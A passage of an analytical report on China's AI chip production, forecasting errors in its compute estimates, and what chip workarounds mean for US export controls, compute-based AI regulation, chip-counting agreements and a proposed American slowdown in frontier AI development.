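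| Source of China's 2026 compute | Forecast | Later estimate | Difference | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 480,000 | 50,000 | −430,000 | Policy |
| Ascends without HBM | 0 | 379,000 | +379,000 | Redesign |
| Ascends with foreign HBM | 0 | 380,000 | +380,000 | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM | 217,000 | 121,000 | −96,000 | Slow memory production |

Policy narrowly caused the largest error. If ten companies had received 10,000 H200s each, instead of five, the policy and redesign errors would be equal. Unlike a redesign, though, a policy change can turn an overestimate into an underestimate within weeks. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that hardly any H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by July. By November, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing let them in,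 The Substrate's forecast would go from nearly ten times too high to about a quarter too low.

McGuire's article shows how much larger the error could have been. It warned of, but did not predict, a scenario in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, more compute than China could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Anyone who used that scenario as a forecast would have been wrong by almost 3 million H100e, more than three times Huawei's yearly output.

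Forecasters get more warning of engineering changes than of changes in Nvidia's Chinese sales, which went from almost nothing to $2.4 billion and back to nothing in about four months. Huawei, for example, sent customers samples of the 950PR in January 2026 and planned full-scale shipments for the second half of the year. Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip made at SMIC takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished product, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. A change in SMIC's production in May therefore barely affects the number of Ascend chips finished that year.

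None of these errors changes the lag much. ChinaTalk puts China's total compute at 2.8 million H100e, and an error of 400,000 in that total would change the lag by about half a month. DeepSeek's researchers thought that losing access to American models for distillation could add at least three months to the lag. Methods and access to other companies' models matter most when forecasting the lag, even though policy and chip design matter most when forecasting compute.

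### A forecast for 2028, worked through

Suppose a forecaster wants to compare how much AI compute Huawei and Nvidia will make in 2028. Epoch AI estimates about 1 million H100e for Huawei, if it uses only Chinese HBM, and about 100 million for Nvidia. The first task is to list everything that could limit China's compute and when each limit might change.

| Constraint | Position in December 2026 | When it may change |
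|---|---|---|
| HBM | Limits Huawei's best chips | Eases from 2027; may stop binding between 2029 and 2031 |
| Logic dies | More than the HBM can use | May start to bind as HBM supply grows |
| Transistor density | Half of TSMC's | About 20% better in 2028; Chinese EUV probably in the 2030s |
| Stacked logic in AI chips | Phone chips only | 2030, by Huawei's plan |
| Legal imports | Beijing withholds approval | Any month |
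| Rented chips abroad | About 1 million H100e | May shrink from February 2027, when US licences become compulsory |

The timing of capacity expansions matters more than the current ranking of bottlenecks. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC aims to make 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and 5 nm within about two years and 500,000 by 2030. If it comes anywhere near the 2030 figure, logic dies will remain plentiful. If it misses badly and CXMT succeeds in memory, logic dies will become the bottleneck.

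The forecaster then allows for Huawei making more than one kind of chip. In Patel and colleagues' baseline, Ascends get enough dies for about 3 million H100e a year, and chips with Chinese HBM use a third of them. If Huawei puts half of the remaining dies into chips with slower memory, that adds 1 million H100e and brings the total to 2 million. This is an assumption, since Epoch AI finds no such chip in Huawei's plans through 2029. But Huawei has changed its plans before, and excluding the option would repeat the main error of 2025.

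Nvidia can use workarounds too. Epoch AI reached its figure of 100 million H100e by assuming that Nvidia puts less memory in each Rubin Ultra. Without that change, the figure would be only about 25 million. A forecaster who counted Huawei's memory-saving chip but not Nvidia's would compare 2 million with 25 million and get a ratio of 12.5, instead of the 50 that comes from counting both.

Workarounds also tend to succeed or fail together. For example, both kinds of Ascend need SMIC's dies, CXMT's memory and the same packaging lines. Suppose each kind has an even chance of reaching 1.5 million H100e in 2028 and otherwise reaches 0.5 million. If the two outcomes were independent, Huawei would have a 25% chance of making 3 million in total, a 50% chance of making 2 million and a 25% chance of making 1 million. If both depended entirely on the same yields, it would have a 50% chance of making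 3 million and a 50% chance of making 1 million. The average is 2 million in both cases, but the highest and lowest totals are twice as likely when the yields are shared. The outcomes are probably partly dependent, so the forecast range should be wider than a simulation with independent inputs gives.

Forecasts need a separate scenario for each possible political decision. If Beijing let in a million H200s a year, China would gain 3 million H100e in 2028 instead of 2 million. Averaging the two at even odds would give a forecast of 2.5 million, which neither decision would produce.

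The same chips look quite different depending on what the forecaster wants to know:

| Measure for 2028 | Chips with Chinese HBM only | Both kinds of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, as a share of Nvidia's | 1% | 2% |
| Memory bandwidth, as a share of Nvidia's | 3.2% | About 4.3% |
| AI systems for every 100 that run on Nvidia's output | 1 to 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Lag, if this were the compute ratio between the two countries | 17.3 months | 14.7 months |

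The bandwidth figure assumes that the chips with slower memory have the same ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth as the 950PR. The number of systems depends on whether arithmetic or bandwidth limits their work.

The lags in the table are too long for a national forecast because they were calculated without older, imported and rented chips. They were also calculated as if both countries put the same share of their chips into their best model. If the leading Chinese developer used a share five times as large, the compute ratio between the two training runs would be 10 and the lag would be 8.6 months. Distillation could shorten the lag further.

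Finally, the forecaster converts the remaining uncertainty about compute into months:

Error in months = 12 × ln(error factor) ÷ (ln 4.1 + ln 6) ≈ 3.75 × ln(error factor)

An error factor of 2, meaning the compute ratio is twice or half what the forecaster thought, shifts the lag by 2.6 months. The difference between 1 million and 3 million H100e for Huawei changes the lag by 4.1 months, and leaving out Nvidia's workaround would change it by 5.2 months. If efficiency grows only 2.7-fold a year, the multiplier rises from 3.75 to 5, so each of these errors shifts the lag by a third more.

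### Early signs and how far to move

The following table gives rough updates to the 2028 example, starting from 2 million H100e for Huawei.

| Sign | Change to the forecast | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM yield reaches twice the assumed level | Huawei's output rises to 3 million | 1.5 months shorter |
| CXMT's HBM output stays at half the assumed level | Output falls to 1.5 million | 1.1 months longer |
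| Orders for hybrid bonders keep doubling | Stacked AI chips may arrive before 2030 | None by 2028 |
| Teardowns find foreign HBM in most 950DTs | More of the output depends on smuggling | Up to 1.1 months longer if the smuggling stops |
| A Chinese EUV machine makes working chips | Denser chips may arrive earlier in the 2030s | None by 2028; later up to 2.6 months shorter |
| A frontier model trained wholly on Chinese chips | Each chip is worth up to four times as much for training as LongCat-2.0's run implied | Up to 5 months shorter |

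CXMT's yields deserve the most attention in 2027. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026) reports that CXMT has sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, a standard one and one modified to raise yields. Large orders for the modified version would be better evidence of progress than another announcement. TrendForce reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing the memory, and that CXMT plans a large expansion in 2027. If those companies buy it, total Chinese output will rise, but Huawei will get a smaller share. Epoch AI already assumes better yields by 2028, so only faster progress should raise the forecast.

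Orders for hybrid bonders are easy to overrate. Besi's total orders reached a record €250 million in the last quarter of 2025, more than double the year before, and its unit orders for hybrid bonders more than doubled again in the next quarter. But Besi sells worldwide, so only its Chinese sales are strong evidence about China. More bonders would also add little total compute if Huawei used them to stack logic, because each stacked chip needs more wafers. They would matter more if Chinese companies used them to stack ordinary memory on logic, which avoids HBM. A million chips like Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000 would add about 526,000 H100e if the chip meets its specifications.

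Teardowns can correct mistakes about where parts come from. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI, so the chip was weak evidence of what Chinese factories could make. The 950DT is the next chip to open. In Epoch AI's estimate, three-quarters of the 950DTs made in 2026 have Chinese memory and a quarter have smuggled foreign memory. A forecaster might consider that estimate as likely as the possibility that all of them have foreign memory. Finding foreign memory in one randomly chosen chip would then lower the probability that Epoch AI is right from 50% to 20%, because that result is four times as likely if all the chips have foreign memory. A second such chip would lower it to about 6%. A single chip with Chinese memory would rule out the all-foreign case, but it wouldn't show how many other chips have it.

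How much an EUV milestone should change the forecast depends heavily on which milestone it is. If the Shenzhen prototype exposed its first wafer, that would show that its light source and optics work together, but it would provide almost no evidence about speed or yield. Working chips in 2028 would support the Chinese authorities' schedule and justify moving the date for volume production a few years earlier. Neither milestone should change the estimate for 2028. Even removing SMIC's entire twofold density disadvantage would shorten the lag by only 2.6 months, and only if logic dies were the limit by then.

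LongCat-2.0 has already shown that Chinese chips can train a large model, so a second model of the same quality would add little evidence. A model that matched the American frontier on private tests as well as public ones would be stronger evidence. Forecasters should also check how many chips the developer used and for how many days, because a good model could result from distillation or from a very large number of chips used inefficiently. If the next developer needs fewer than two domestic chips to match one H100, compared with about seven for LongCat-2.0, the chips are performing roughly as their specifications suggest. The five-month effect in the table applies to a country that trains only on its own chips. Domestic chips supply about a third of China's compute today, so the same improvement would now have an effect of about one month.

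Two political decisions could matter more than most of these signs in early 2027. If Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong, China's total compute will rise by about a fifth and the lag should shorten by 0.7 months. If the American licensing rule ends all rentals abroad, the lag should grow by 1.7 months. Developers need time to train new models, so the measured lag will change later than the chip count.

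Chip prices may show a change before anyone publishes production figures. The price of Huawei's 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during 2026, according to TrendForce, and China Economic Review reports that Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20–30% in two months. Both increases are consistent with a memory shortage. A fall in prices could come from more HBM, the release of the H200s or weaker demand. If Huawei's shipments rose while its prices fell, and Beijing still held back the H200s, better memory supply would be the most likely explanation.

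## What workarounds mean for policies that act through chips

The United States tries to limit China's AI capability by denying it chips and chipmaking tools. The European Union and California instead attach legal duties to models whose training takes more than a set number of operations. Researchers have also proposed international agreements that inspectors would verify by counting chips. Chiplets, older processes and larger clusters make chip denial and chip counting less effective, but they don't affect a threshold based on training operations, because an operation counts the same on any chip. Better algorithms are the main threat to that threshold.

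### How US rules measure a chip

Under the 2022 rule, a designer could have escaped the limit on total processing performance (TPP) by dividing a chip. An H100 scores about 16,000, well over the limit of 4,800, but four dies a quarter of its size would score 4,000 each. The 2023 rule therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

The H100's die covers 814 mm², so its density is about 20. Splitting the die reduces TPP and area equally, and each piece still scores about 20. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the limits that followed:

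| Tier | Rules cover a chip with |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP above 1,600 falls outside both tiers only if it is slow for its size. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP just under 2,400 on a die as large as the H100's, which gives it a performance density of 2.9.

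Neither measure includes memory, so the H20 could have fast memory and still comply. The rules separately cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre they occupy. This generally allows HBM2 and blocks HBM2E and later generations. The limit doesn't apply to memory already in a package with a processor, and smugglers use this gap. It also doesn't stop Huawei from designing chips around ordinary Chinese DRAM.

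Limits on single chips also do little to prevent large clusters. By Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, Nvidia's B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 5.16 times the TPP per dollar. Compared with the H200, it has 3.54 times the TPP and 2.57 times the TPP per dollar. A Chinese company that could import H200s freely could match the peak speed of a B300 cluster by spending about two and a half times as much on chips, plus the cost of a bigger network and more electricity.

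Two newer rules do limit totals. One caps licensed sales to China at half of US sales of the same product, and the other limits how much foreign compute a Chinese company can rent without a licence.

### Options for tighter denial

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei backed in November: the MATCH Act on lithography machines; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip exports; and the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to verify their location.

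In a location check, a server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The checks would expose an Nvidia chip that had moved from Malaysia to mainland China, but would do nothing about Huawei's chips.

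Washington could also restrict exports of hybrid bonding tools, most of which it doesn't currently control. At first this would reduce China's compute only slightly, since Huawei doesn't plan a stacked AI chip until about 2030 and stacking logic uses more wafers per chip. It would sooner affect companies such as Dongfang Suanxin, which bonds ordinary memory to 14 nm logic to avoid HBM. But Chinese firms have already bought many bonders, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura now sells its own.

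Another option is to let Nvidia sell China only chips that are no better than China's own. Huawei's 910C scores roughly 12,000 TPP and its Ascend 950 about 8,000, so this cap would block the H200 today. But if Huawei quadruples its chips' speed by late 2028, as it plans, the cap would rise to about 32,000, well above the current limit of 21,000 for chips that Washington will consider licensing. China could then buy better American chips even though its own compute per wafer had risen by only a fifth.

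A cap based on performance density would avoid this. The Ascend 950 has a performance density of about 10, and its successors would reach only about 12 by 2028, because a larger package adds area as well as speed. Under such a cap, Nvidia could sell China only chips with about half the H200's density or less.

Tighter controls may also speed up substitution. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by accelerating the rival's innovation, while lax ones encourage evasion. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any performance gap created by export controls will last long, and think investing in frontier research is a better way to stay ahead.

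The H200 episode weakens the case for loosening chip sales on these grounds. Beijing kept most of the chips out, so substitution continued even though Washington had approved the sales. The objection is stronger for tools that Chinese factories still choose to buy abroad. For example, a ban on foreign bonders would push customers who now prefer Naura's competitors to buy from Naura.

### Limits on training compute

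The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ and required developers to report training runs above it, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law later that year, also uses 10²⁶ and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

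These numbers stand in for capability, and better methods change how much capability each number represents:

Years until a margin disappears = ln(margin) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes ten times as much compute as the legal limit. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, then after 1.3 years a developer can reach that capability without crossing the limit. At 2.7-fold growth it takes 2.3 years, and at 50-fold, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues gave, it takes about seven months.

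The AI Act came into force in August 2024. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train then would take about 1.5 × 10²³ now if training efficiency grew sixfold a year, or about 10²⁴ if it grew 2.7-fold a year.

The compute thresholds already do a poor job of sorting models by capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are below it, even though both score higher than Llama on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American threshold.

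Developers can also stay under a limit deliberately. Ansari gives the example of a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and sells a smaller one distilled from it. A developer can instead fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, or let a model use more compute on each answer. Regulators rely on the figures that developers report and have no independent way to check them.

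One remedy is to lower the compute limit whenever a new model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10²³ in two years. A training run of that size costs about $400,000 on rented H100s, so the law would soon cover many universities and small companies.

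Ansari also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's limit to 10²⁶. A higher limit would keep the number of regulated developers manageable as training runs grow, but it would exempt more capable models. No single limit can both cover a fixed level of capability and apply to only a few companies. The Commission can change the limit without a new law, but the Act has no formula for doing so.

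Regulators can also test the models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute does this by agreement with developers, with no compute threshold. The EU can classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei has moved in the same direction. In September he considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, but by November he preferred blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

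Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Also, before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, but learns what the model can do only during or after training. A compute limit is therefore still useful for deciding which models to test, provided the limit is low and the consequences of crossing it are mild.

### Agreements that count chips

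Chip counting works best when few factories can make the chips. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen facilities made chips below 14 nm in 2023, and that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated production below 7 nm. Inspectors could give each AI chip an identity number at the factory and track it until it is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Countries could then agree to limit how many chips each may have or the size of training runs.

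Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a system that would combine a worldwide chip registry and production limits with hardware that stops a chip after a set number of operations. They acknowledge that parts of the system, especially the hardware changes, aren't ready to use.

Ansari describes a design that puts 10,000 security blocks on a chip. Each block would disable part of the chip unless the block received a fresh licence. The blocks would take up little space, since each has fewer than 40,000 transistors and together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

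Such devices are hard to make trustworthy. Ansari argues that even a government laboratory couldn't tamper with thousands of finished chips one by one, but that a compromised factory could put the same flaw into an entire production run. A country with its own chip factories has that opportunity. Ansari therefore recommends the standard nuclear inspectors use, which requires that cheating leave evidence even if nobody can prevent it.

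SMIC's progress makes counting chips harder because diverting a small share of its output would be enough for a frontier training run. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 43,000 H100-equivalents. SMIC could make the logic dies for enough Ascend 950s to supply that compute from about 3,400 wafers, before packaging losses. That is less than 0.5% of its expected 7 nm-class output for 2026.

If older factories can make useful AI chips, inspectors will have to watch many more sites. Counting advanced factories and HBM stacks would miss Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000, which needs neither. About 82,000 DF1000s would supply the same 43,000 H100e if the chip meets its specifications. Inspectors can now use ASML's sales records to find factories with immersion machines, but those records won't help once Chinese toolmakers supply such machines in volume.

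Inspectors would also start with a poor inventory of existing chips. ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled chips in China spans more than 1.1 million H100e, enough for over 25 such training runs at once. A registry that began with new chips would miss the smuggled chips and the millions already in use elsewhere.

Weaker chips make a secret cluster easier to find, because they use more electricity for the same computing power. At the efficiency of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, 43,000 H100e would draw about 80 megawatts, compared with 35 for Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Inspectors could look for the power supply or the heat. They would then have to visit the site, because they couldn't tell AI training from weather modelling or other supercomputing by electricity use alone.

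A developer could spread the training over several smaller sites instead. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one run exchanged data only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

Inspections, electricity monitoring and cloud companies' records are available now. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then China may make most of its own AI chips, so an agreement would depend on whether China was willing to put the meters in those chips.

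### The lead as room for a slowdown

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

One of the proposals would legally require a company to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. Parekh also reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. The measured average lead of seven months is near the bottom of that range.

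One wait of two or three months would fit within that lead, but the wait would apply to each major advance. If American companies made two such advances a year and each wait stopped all progress, they would lose four to six months a year. A seven-month lead would then last 14 to 21 months if China didn't slow down.

The actual loss should be smaller, because American researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait, and Chinese developers who copy American methods or distil American models would have less to copy.

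Anthropic has begun with smaller steps, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. When a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But six weeks is less than the uncertainty in the measured lag of China's Kimi K3.

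In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A seven-month lead can't provide that much time by itself, so his plan also depends on China slowing down or falling further behind. He wants both, through coordination with Beijing and continued export controls.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought thinks the United States has room to slow down even if it loses its lead in models. Parrack puts America's total compute advantage at nine to one and a leading American laboratory's advantage over a Chinese one at about 3.5 to one. Parrack estimates that the American laboratory's advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's when both have equally capable AI.

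At that speed, an American laboratory whose Chinese rival had caught up could rebuild a seven-month lead in about 15 months, if neither copied the other. But if workarounds doubled the Chinese laboratory's compute, then by the same relation the American one would be only about 1.3 times as fast, and rebuilding the lead would take about 28 months. A slowdown is therefore more sensitive to errors in the chip count than the present lag is.

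Parrack adds that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models or copy the methods behind them, and that a slower pace gives companies time to improve security. Parrack also notes that accidents and forced pauses have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose less time than it seems.

Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. His objection applies more to a halt, which Amodei also opposes, than to a 90-day wait. Qi's article, in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, also cites Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. That suspicion makes an agreement harder, because Amodei's plan asks Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington keeps restricting China's access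 to chips.

### How long each policy may work

The dates below combine the estimates above with the hardware forecasts in earlier sections. They are rough, and a political decision could end any of these policies sooner.

| Policy | Likely period of usefulness | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Denying EUV machines | Until 2030–2039 | China can't make its own in volume before then |
| Denying HBM | Until 2029–2031 | CXMT's output of working HBM grows gradually |
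| Limiting the speed of each exported chip to 21,000 TPP | Until 2027–2028 | Huawei's chips match the H200's peak speed in 2027 and pass the limit in 2028 |
| The EU's 10²⁵ limit, with a tenfold margin when the Act came into force | Until late 2025 to late 2026 | Efficiency grows between 2.7-fold and sixfold a year |
| A new compute limit set today with a tenfold margin | Until early 2028 to spring 2029 | The same growth in efficiency |
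| Verifying an agreement by counting chips at advanced factories | Until 2028–2031 | Chinese immersion machines reach volume production in that period, and 14 nm AI chips aren't competitive sooner |
| An American slowdown from January 2027 that relies only on a seven-month lead | Until March to October 2028 | Two waits a year stop all American progress and China doesn't slow down |
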